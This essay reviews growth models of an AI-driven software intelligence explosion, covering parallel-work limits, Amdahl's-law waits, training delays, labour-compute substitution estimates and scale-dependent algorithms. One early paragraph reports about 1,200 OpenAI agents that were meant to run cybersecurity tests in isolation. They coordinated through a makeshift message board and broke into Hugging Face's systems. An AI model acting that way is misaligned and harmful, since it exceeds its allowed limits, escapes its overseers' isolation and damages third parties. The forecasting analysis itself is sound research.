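He suggests an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This would show when additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how far better coordination tools postpone that point. The fixed period is essential because it helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a problem as people work on it for longer. The paper adds that researchers could check whether past NanoGPT improvements work independently of one another.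 If they do, a large team could have found them all at the same time. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, they probably had to come in order.

Real incidents provide a few hints about coordination but none about φ. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evidently, this many agents can work together without anyone having planned it. But a growth model needs an estimate of how much more they achieved than a hundred agents would have, and the incident doesn't provide one.

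Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and claims only that the usual evidence for one is incomplete. His model has no permanent speed limit, because better tools could make a pace that is impossible today routine. If r is below 1, progress on fixed inputs won't explode in his model either, but if r is above 1, the question remains open until someone measures φ. Leaving out parallelization technology therefore either makes the feedback look too strong or makes no difference.

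His argument also applies only to gains from having more researchers. AI systems might develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue. They presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that keeping researchers together would help research considerably. They could eventually be more intellectually diverse than a human team of the same size. Today they are much less diverse, which Trammell regards as a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

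### When a fifth of the time is fixed

Even a perfectly coordinated team has to wait for some things. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much such waiting matters, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research. If AI makes a fraction f of a project S times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

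Take an illustrative project that lasts 100 days, 20 of which go on waiting that nobody can shorten.

| Speed-up of the other 80 days | Project length | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times | 28 days | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times | 20.8 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 20 days | 5 | 100% |

The tenfold speed-up saves 72 days. Making the work another ten times faster saves only about seven more, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting.

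The last column shows how the feedback weakens. A further 1% increase in working speed shortens the project by 1% of the time not spent waiting, so it raises the pace by 0.8% at the start but by only 0.29% after the tenfold speed-up. Suppose that a measured feedback strength, r, of 1.39 already reflects the 20% of project time spent waiting today, and that working speed rises in proportion to software quality. If we count only the later decline, to avoid the double counting described earlier, r falls to 1 when the work is about three times as fast as today, and to 0.5 when it is ten times as fast.

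This calculation is pessimistic because it treats all AI research as a single chain of projects, each of which needs the result of the one before. A company can start other projects while it waits, and if those projects are independent, waiting delays each result without limiting how many arrive per month. The ceiling of five applies in full only to the longest chain of dependent steps. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, since the bottlenecks may change as AI improves. The 20% share is also an assumption. A fixed share of 5% would raise the ceiling to 20 times, and a share of 1% would raise it to 100 times.

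### Training runs and other waits

The longest wait in AI research appears to be the training run for a new model, which Chan and colleagues say takes three months or more. They know of no direct evidence on how much such waits would limit progress.

Their extrapolation begins with software quality doubling every 4.5 months and ends with a pace ten times as fast, or one doubling about every two weeks. If training runs still took three months, software quality would double six or seven times during a single run. Each new model would be out of date long before its training finished, and the AI systems doing the research would be several doublings behind the best available methods. The assumption that research effort rises immediately with software quality would no longer hold.

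The steps before and after training also take time. Researchers need experimental results before they can settle the design of the next model, and some experiments have to run for a long time to be informative. (Whether there is enough compute to run them is a separate problem.) After training, the company has to evaluate the model and fit it into its research tools before the improvement in software can begin to produce further improvements.

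### The time between rounds

Ord includes this wait in the mathematics. He calls the time that one pass through the feedback loop takes the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics. It ranges from seconds for an AI agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, to months for better training methods, to decades for new kinds of chip-making equipment.

In the law of motion, software improves continuously, and if r is above 1, its quality becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If research instead proceeds in rounds of fixed length, there is no singularity, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each round adds a finite amount. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², for example, A rises from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, the successive values are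 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A still grows far faster than exponentially, but it remains finite.

A singularity requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If the first round lasts three months and each later round is 10% shorter, infinitely many fit into 30 months. If the rounds instead last 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, and so on (three months divided by the number of the round), they shrink faster at first, but their total length has no limit. If infinitely many rounds do fit, a fixed rise in software quality per round is enough for a singularity.

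Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can come arbitrarily close to zero. Nobody expects infinite software quality anyway, so his analysis is more useful for showing what happens once rounds stop getting shorter. If each round improves software quality by the same percentage, growth accelerates while rounds are shrinking and then settles into a steady exponential. Growth could still end up much faster than it was at the start. If every round doubles software quality, going from one round a year to one a month raises annual growth from twofold to 4,096-fold.

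An agent can redesign its scaffolding many times in an hour, but Ord expects the gains from such short loops to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He wants the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and later reinforcement learning. Doubling times, which forecasters usually track, can't replace this information. They can fall towards zero just because each round brings a bigger improvement, even if the rounds never get shorter.

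### How a delay limits acceleration

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a continuous equation in which research productivity depends on how capable AI was some time earlier, because an improvement has to go through training, evaluation and deployment before it helps with research. The model's reproduction number, N, is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if N is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

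The length of the delay doesn't affect N, so a longer wait can't by itself turn acceleration into deceleration. What it does limit is the rate of amplification. With a delay of τ (tau) years, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than

ln(N) / τ

per year, however much research effort is available. In other words, it can grow at most N-fold in the time that one improvement takes to come back around the loop.

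Under full automation, if every improvement reaches the next system, the law of motion with a delay has the same form, with N equal to r. With r at 1.39, the growth rate of software quality can therefore rise by at most about 39% per delay, so a tenfold acceleration takes at least about seven delays. Burtsev uses a half-year delay, which makes the minimum three and a half years, compared with 17 months in Chan and colleagues' extrapolation. A three-month delay would make the minimum 21 months. A one-month delay would make it only seven months, and the other terms in the equation would matter more.

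Burtsev chose a delay of half a year as a plausible value and did not estimate it from data. His main scenarios all use the same delay, and where he varies it, he changes other parameters too. The simulated dates therefore can't show how much the delay matters on its own.

Acceleration stops in Ord's example once rounds have a fixed length, but continues in Burtsev's model if N is above 1, because the models differ in how much each round achieves. In Ord's example, every round improves software by the same percentage. In Burtsev's model with N above 1, each round tends to bring more doublings than the one before, because the research workforce has grown in the meantime. Whether this would happen depends on the limit to parallel work, which affects how much a larger workforce can achieve in the same few months. If AI researchers can't usefully divide the extra work, progress will look more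 like Ord's steady exponential.

### Faster researchers and shorter runs

So far, AI has contributed to research mainly by increasing the number of researchers. But AI systems can also think faster than people, which shortens the time a chain of reasoning takes in a way that running more copies of a system can't.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models human effort in AI-assisted work, takes this distinction to an extreme by treating insight as fundamentally serial. In its model, more copies can tune settings, run scaling experiments and optimise code, but they can't produce a new architecture or theory any sooner. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher, by contrast, could get through a year of serial thought in under four days. The point about speed doesn't depend on the claim about copies, which follows from the model's assumptions and seems too strong. Trammell's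 example of Einstein and Bohr suggests that a second, different mind can help with insight.

A headcount doesn't capture the advantage of speed. Chan and colleagues estimate, by counting tokens, that OpenAI's chips could support a workforce equal to 20 million researchers. The same tokens could come from 200,000 systems, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Suppose that extra copies contribute with a λ of 0.5, so that progress grows with the square root of their number, while doubling everyone's speed doubles the rate of discovery. The 200,000 fast systems would then make ten times as much progress as 20 million at human speed. A forecast that applied the penalty for parallel work to all 20 million would be too low by a factor of ten.

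The tenfold figure is an upper limit, though. Running a model faster usually reduces the total number of tokens a given set of chips can produce, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. In the project with 20 days of fixed waiting, researchers who think 100 times as fast finish only 4.8 times as quickly.

Companies can shorten some of the waits by making training more efficient, since a run that needs less computation finishes sooner on the same chips. In the extrapolation to a tenfold pace, software quality doubles about nine times. If four of those doublings went into shortening training runs, a three-month run would take less than six days, but only about five doublings would remain for making the systems more capable. A forecast that uses all nine for both purposes counts the same gains twice.

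A company can also keep improving a model that it has already trained. Chan and colleagues suggest repeated post-training enhancements to avoid long training runs, citing 2023 work by Davidson, Denain and others on improving AI capabilities without expensive retraining. The company can use each enhancement in its research without another full training run, which shortens the effective delay. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far post-training or shorter runs can go, and Ord's doubts about repeatedly improving the scaffolding around a fixed model also apply here.

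### Effects on a forecast

Whether progress accelerates depends mostly on the limit to parallel work. As r rises from 1.2 to 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the value of φ needed for acceleration falls from 0.83 to 0.53. A fixed delay does not change this threshold. A fixed amount of work time that nobody can shorten is a bigger obstacle to acceleration, because it takes up a growing share of each project and eventually pushes the feedback strength below 1, at least where projects depend on one another.

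These limits have a larger and more certain effect on speed. Forethought guessed that the doubling time of software quality would fall to a month or two after full automation. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and 20% of that time is fixed, the rest of the work would have to become about 3.3 times as fast to reach two months, and 36 times as fast to reach one. No amount of research effort could bring the doubling time below about 27 days. Even so, AI progress could be very fast without any acceleration. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-only progress every year, with many of the same dangers as an explosion.

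Waiting doesn't change the ceiling on software quality for a given stock of chips, but it can end the acceleration earlier. If P starts at ten times the research effort in use and φ is 0.5, the limit binds after software quality has risen 100-fold. With λ at 1 and r at 1.39, the pace of progress would peak at just under four times its initial level. Each later doubling of software quality would take about 16% longer than the one before.

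A slower software loop also gives other inputs more time to grow. Companies could install many more chips in three and a half years than in 17 months, so assuming fixed compute becomes less realistic as the waits in research get longer.

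## Compute for experiments and for training

A software intelligence explosion is limited to the chips available at its start. Researchers need those chips to test ideas, and some of the best ideas reach their full value only in very large training runs. Both limits are hard to see in historical data because compute was growing quickly.

### More researchers on the same chips

Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

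R = [s L^ρ + (1−s) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

As before, L is research labour, E is experimental compute and s is labour's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The two earlier equations for research effort are the cases σ = 1 and σ = 0.5. In the table below, both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, compute stays fixed, and r is 1.39.

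| σ | Research effort with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour | Feedback strength at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 1.26 |

If σ is near 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers have none to use. If σ is 1, every doubling of labour brings the same 41% gain. If σ is above 1, labour gradually replaces compute. The feedback strength starts at 0.70 in the last three rows, so progress slows at first in all of them. But with σ at 2, the feedback strength passes 1 once labour has grown about 6.6-fold, and a sudden jump in AI labour could take a company past that point immediately.

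Whitfill and Wu work out what explosive growth requires for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. But with a negative β, even a constant human workforce would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

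The change at σ = 1 is more gradual than these conditions suggest. With equal weights, the ceiling rises from twofold at σ = 0.5 to about 500-fold at σ = 0.9. The 500-fold ceiling would hardly affect a forecast for the next few years, though the feedback would weaken on the way to it.

It isn't obvious whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research is above or below 1. More researchers, or better ones, could design experiments more carefully and learn from small runs what now takes large ones. But they eventually have to test each idea, and testing takes compute.

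### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should buy so much more of it that compute's share of spending rises. When wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, for example, σ is about 2 if compute per employee rises by 20% and about 0.5 if it rises by only 5%.

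The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on the rental cost, per unit of computation, of the chips each company probably had.

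Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of each company's estimated training compute in every year. They based that ratio on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

With these data, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

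Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = x E/T

T is the compute used for frontier training, and x is the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn enough from it. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

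The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, computation became cheaper and experiments became more expensive. Companies used much more computation per employee as its relative price fell, which looks like substitution. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment of a given size relative to them rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for experiments, and wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if researchers can't replace experiments.

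Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression would have left σ unchanged, but it removed the whole effect. Companies probably bought so much compute partly because they expected larger models to be better, and the first version treats those purchases as a response to prices.

The second version depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so relative prices can explain only headcount. An estimate near zero is therefore rather indirect evidence about experiments, because it means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies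 facing higher relative wages did not employ noticeably fewer people.

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these variations as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1. (Its standard error is 0.10, so it could also be slightly above 1.) With equal weights and 100 times the labour, research effort rises 35-fold at a σ of 2.58 but only sevenfold at 0.89. If r is 1.39, the feedback strength at that point is 1.31 with the higher σ and 0.51 with the lower. Changing how chips are priced is therefore enough to reverse the forecast, even for someone who rejects the argument about frontier experiments.

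### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

As described earlier, Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the compute bottleneck by letting the same chips run more experiments. Whether this helps depends on what the experiments have to keep up with.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for its frontier training run and has 9,000 for experiments. A useful experiment takes 10 units, so the company can run 900. If software quality doubles, each of those experiments takes only 5 units, and the company could run 1,800. But it also uses the better software to train a better model on the same 1,000 units. If an experiment must use a hundredth as much compute as the frontier run to be informative about that model, it still takes 10 units, and the company can again run only 900.

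In the formula, better software raises the effective amounts of E and T equally, so their ratio stays the same. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, greater efficiency doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of useful experiments the company can run stops shrinking but doesn't grow, even as the number of researchers increases.

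A rise in x would help by letting researchers learn more from smaller runs. If experiments are the scarce input and σ is near 0, research effort grows only as fast as x. The condition for acceleration then has the same form as Trammell's limit to parallel work. With r at 1.39, each 1% improvement in software quality would have to raise x by at least 0.72%. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, and nobody has measured how it changes.

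Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. Companies might also use approaches that need less compute, or find some improvements without experiments. However, researchers may learn little from small experiments about methods that matter only at much larger scales.

Omitting gains in x makes the feedback look too weak, while omitting experimental compute makes it look too strong unless labour can easily replace compute.

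### How companies divide their compute

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to those final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the training runs itself, and its range for GPT-4.5 is from 40,000 chips for 90 days to 100,000 chips for 165 days.

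Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' models. Final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, small fractions of OpenAI's budget, so final runs seem to take a minority of compute spending whatever the size of the budget.

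These are shares of spending. Experiments' share of computation is probably lower, because they fail, wait in queues and leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

When a tenth of research compute goes to final training runs, moving chips from those runs to experiments does little to relieve a shortage. Even if OpenAI had done no final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else.

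Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a constant third of training compute, whereas the Epoch AI estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. (OpenAI's own "training" category evidently includes a lot of experimentation.) A constant ratio drops out of the regression, so its level doesn't affect the estimate of σ, but a changing ratio would affect it a great deal. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's research compute spending was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The ratio seems to have changed sharply in the year after the data end, so it is hard to believe it was constant for the ten years before.

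When the stock of chips is fixed, chips that run AI researchers aren't available for experiments, so a forecast that gives the whole stock to both counts it twice. In a July 2026 statement cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute that runs coding models for internal use had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share itself isn't public.

At present, these companies' stocks of compute are all far from fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

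### Gains that appear only at scale

If discoveries need ever larger training runs to pay off, experiments are only a small part of why fixed compute matters. Forecasters usually express software quality as a single number, as if a better method saved the same fraction of compute in every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption.

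They began with an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, often an older one, and measured the change in compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text one step at a time), made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

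Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token. The total gain was still only about 76-fold, and the estimate they were trying to explain was almost 300 times larger.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted curves to the results. Prediction error fell toward a fixed minimum as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage, meaning how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same error, by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high prediction error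 to 29-fold at a lower one. A Transformer without its post-2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components made almost no difference to how performance improves with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to a frontier training run of 2023, at about 10^22 operations. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies compute efficiency by 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the discovery, around 2022, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data, a mistake that wastes a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Over eleven years, software efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year at the frontier, but only about 1.5 a year at small scale.

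This affects r because growth in compute can look like software progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same design, each trained on more compute than the last. They calculate that the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to a plain Transformer. An analyst who measures progress against an old method can therefore record steady software growth that would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

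The error could be large. An annual gain of 63% is a logarithmic rate of 0.49, nearly half of the 1.1 in the OpenAI figures that gave an r of 0.96. If that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, r for a fixed stock of chips would be about 0.53. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much of the published growth came from larger runs. Chan and colleagues agree that counting such gains as software progress makes r too high for a world in which compute is fixed or grows slowly. If compute keeps growing as before, the measured rate of progress remains a reasonable guide, though some of the gains attributed to software still depend on compute.

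Gundlach and colleagues' result is more certain in direction than in size. The Transformer's advantage widens within the range they tested, and earlier work found gains of 20 to 50 times at a scale between their experiments and the frontier. But the 3,360-fold total comes from extending a curve across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM exponent is less certain because few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The study also covers only the period up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and most reinforcement learning.

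The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips of a model first sold in 2017. They show that researchers can learn a lot from tiny runs, but also that what they learn can be uncertain. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, so a company short of compute could fail to discover it.

### When training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a stylised model to show what scale dependence could do to the feedback loop. The conventional assumption is that capability C is software quality times training compute:

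C = A · T

In an extreme version of scale dependence, better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose training compute, T, is 100. If software quality rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the conventional model. If software quality then rises to a million, capability stays at 10,000. Doubling training compute to 200 would raise capability to 40,000, because better methods that can use the extra compute are already available.

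An outsider who knows only C and T and calculates software quality as C/T might not notice the problem. If methods have been ahead of compute all along, C/T equals T, and measured software quality grows exactly as fast as compute. The data would show rapid software progress and a sizable r. But once training compute stopped growing, further research would add nothing to capability, and the feedback strength would be zero.

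How soon such a stall would arrive depends on how far A is below T today, which the model doesn't specify. The stall would probably be more gradual than in the model. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM shrinks at small scale but doesn't vanish, so better methods should still bring some improvement on fixed compute.

Even a partial effect would change Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Their threshold of 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the assumption that a gain in software quality improves capability as much as an equal gain in compute. If the software gain improves capability only half as much, the threshold rises to about 31%, further above their estimate of 9% for recent systems.

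### Research aimed at small scale

The same appendix contains a counterargument. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and companies wanted ways to use it. If chips had been scarce, nobody would have had much reason to look for such methods, or been able to test them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Rapid progress on fixed compute might still be possible, but research would have to change direction.

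One figure in their paper supports this. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, much faster than the 1.5 times a year in Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results, even though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Some of the gain may come from using chips more fully, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations. The gain is also in matching an old result with less compute, whereas an intelligence explosion would need a much better result from the same compute.

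If companies researched methods for small training runs, they could also test those methods at full size. They would then depend less on extrapolation, and the shortage of experiments would ease. But the resulting models would have to outperform frontier systems trained on vastly more compute, or at least help with research as much as those systems do.

Historical estimates of r can't show how productive this research would be, because they mostly measure research in a different direction. Easy discoveries might remain because fewer people have looked for them, or there might be few to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Excluding all scale-dependent gains makes r too low if researchers can redirect their efforts,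 and including them all makes it too high if they can't.

### Evidence that would settle these questions

The best way to measure σ would be to give research teams inside a company randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

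The survey would be cheap, but few managers could tell whether σ is 0.5 or 2, because doubling labour on fixed compute raises research effort by 33% in the first case and 46% in the second (see the first table in this section). With 100 times the labour, research effort rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. Only AI agents make a comparison on that scale practical, so experiments with them should reveal much more about σ than the survey would, provided that the tasks resemble frontier research.

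Outsiders would need company records to find out whether experiments must grow with frontier runs. Those records would have to show how well small experiments predicted the results of large ones, and whether the smallest useful experiment has been shrinking relative to the final run. Data on how companies split compute between experiments and final runs over several years would replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption. Denain and Wu expect that some of this information may become public if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX sell shares.

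To account for scale dependence, researchers would need to measure software efficiency at several fixed amounts of compute, with methods developed since 2023. They could then calculate r separately for each scale. The counterargument about redirected research needs a separate test. For instance, researchers could have AI agents improve training under a small fixed budget and record how long the gains continue.

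## Chips and software designed for each other

The gain from running better software on a fixed stock of chips depends partly on how well the software suits the chips. Codesign means designing chips and algorithms for each other, so the resulting gain depends on both. The main growth models of AI research have no term for such gains. They either multiply hardware and software as separate quantities or hold hardware fixed and study software alone.

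### A new attention program for each chip

Attention is the step in which a Transformer calculates how strongly each token should draw on the others. A simple program writes a large table of comparisons to the chip's main memory and then reads it back, which can take longer than the calculations themselves. FlashAttention, a widely used alternative, processes the table in tiles small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. It produces the same result, apart from rounding, in less time.

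The best way to arrange this work changes with each generation of chips. Developers wrote FlashAttention-3 for Nvidia's Hopper chips and FlashAttention-4 for their successors, Blackwell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, explains why Blackwell needed a new version. Blackwell multiplies matrices twice as fast as Hopper, but its fast memory and the units that calculate exponentials improved less. Attention uses exponentials to turn comparison scores into weights, so on Blackwell the exponentials and memory traffic limit its speed. FlashAttention-4 replaces some of the exponentials with polynomial approximations that run on other parts of the chip, and it skips some of the rescaling that earlier versions did for every tile.

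Without such changes, much of the new chip's speed would be wasted. If multiplication took half the running time on the old chip, and the steps ran one after another, doubling only the speed of multiplication would make the program just 1.33 times as fast.

*GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026), a simulator for testing chip and program designs together, supports this account. On a simulated Blackwell chip, FlashAttention-4 outperformed a version of FlashAttention-3 adapted to run on it, because Blackwell works best with larger blocks of work and looser links between stages. The developers had no Blackwell chip, so they could only compare their simulated speeds with published ones, which they describe as a coarse and preliminary check.

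FlashAttention-4 also left room for improvement. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average throughput gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases on a Blackwell chip. Throughput rose 13.0% in one group of cases and fell 1.5% in another. A forecast that holds hardware fixed should include gains like these, since they need no new chips, but they are small compared with the rough tripling of the field's software efficiency each year.

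### DeepSeek's choices

The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its V3 model around its hardware and trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). According to the paper, the memory needs of large language models grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50%. Much of the design therefore aims to save memory.

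| Design choice | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Eight-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the model's weights | Half the memory |
| Compressing the record of earlier tokens that attention consults | 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Mixture of experts: 37 billion of 671 billion parameters work on each token | 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B |

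The last saving is smaller when DeepSeek's design is compared with Qwen 72B, a smaller model that also uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen 72B needs 394 billion operations, so DeepSeek's design saves only a little over a third.

A mixture of experts also makes the network between chips more important. Each token goes to nine small sub-networks, or experts, which sit on different chips, and the results must return before the next layer can start. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a common type of network would limit the model to about 67 tokens a second for each user, even if everything else worked perfectly. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with 18 times the bandwidth, would raise the limit to about 1,200, though nobody had tested this figure. A growth model would count the mixture of experts as software and the faster network as hardware, but their gains are hard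 to separate because each is more useful with the other.

Number formats have the same property. Blackwell chips run fastest with eight-bit and four-bit numbers, which are so coarse that each small block of them needs its own scaling factor. The chip requires these blocks to lie along the direction in which a matrix multiplication adds up its terms. In training, every matrix in the attention step takes part in two multiplications that add up along different directions, so a conventional program generally has to prepare two low-precision versions of each matrix. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids the second version by sharing one scaling factor across 32 consecutive tokens and the full width of an attention head. The chip already had the extra speed, but attention training couldn't use it fully until someone found a suitable layout.

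DeepSeek's engineers also used their experience to suggest changes to future chips, including more accurate low-precision arithmetic and networks with shorter delays.

### AI on both sides

AI systems have begun to work on chips and on the programs that run on them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that proposes programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. The agent sped up an important matrix multiplication routine in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

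AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5%, and a scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These gains, which the company reported itself, are small compared with a year of normal progress. The time saved for researchers may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising this kind of routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

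AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google included the change in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, calls the agent a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Neither announcement reports how much the chips improved, so they establish that this feedback loop exists but not that it is strong. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better chip design tools. The share of the design work that AI could take over may be new.

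### Separate terms for hardware and software

Epoch AI's *GATE* has one equation for hardware efficiency, H, and another for software efficiency. In both, research spending raises efficiency, further gains get harder to find, and growth slows as efficiency nears a physical or computational limit. Writing A for software efficiency, the cost of a unit of effective compute is

1 / (H × A)

Doubling either term halves the cost, whatever the value of the other.

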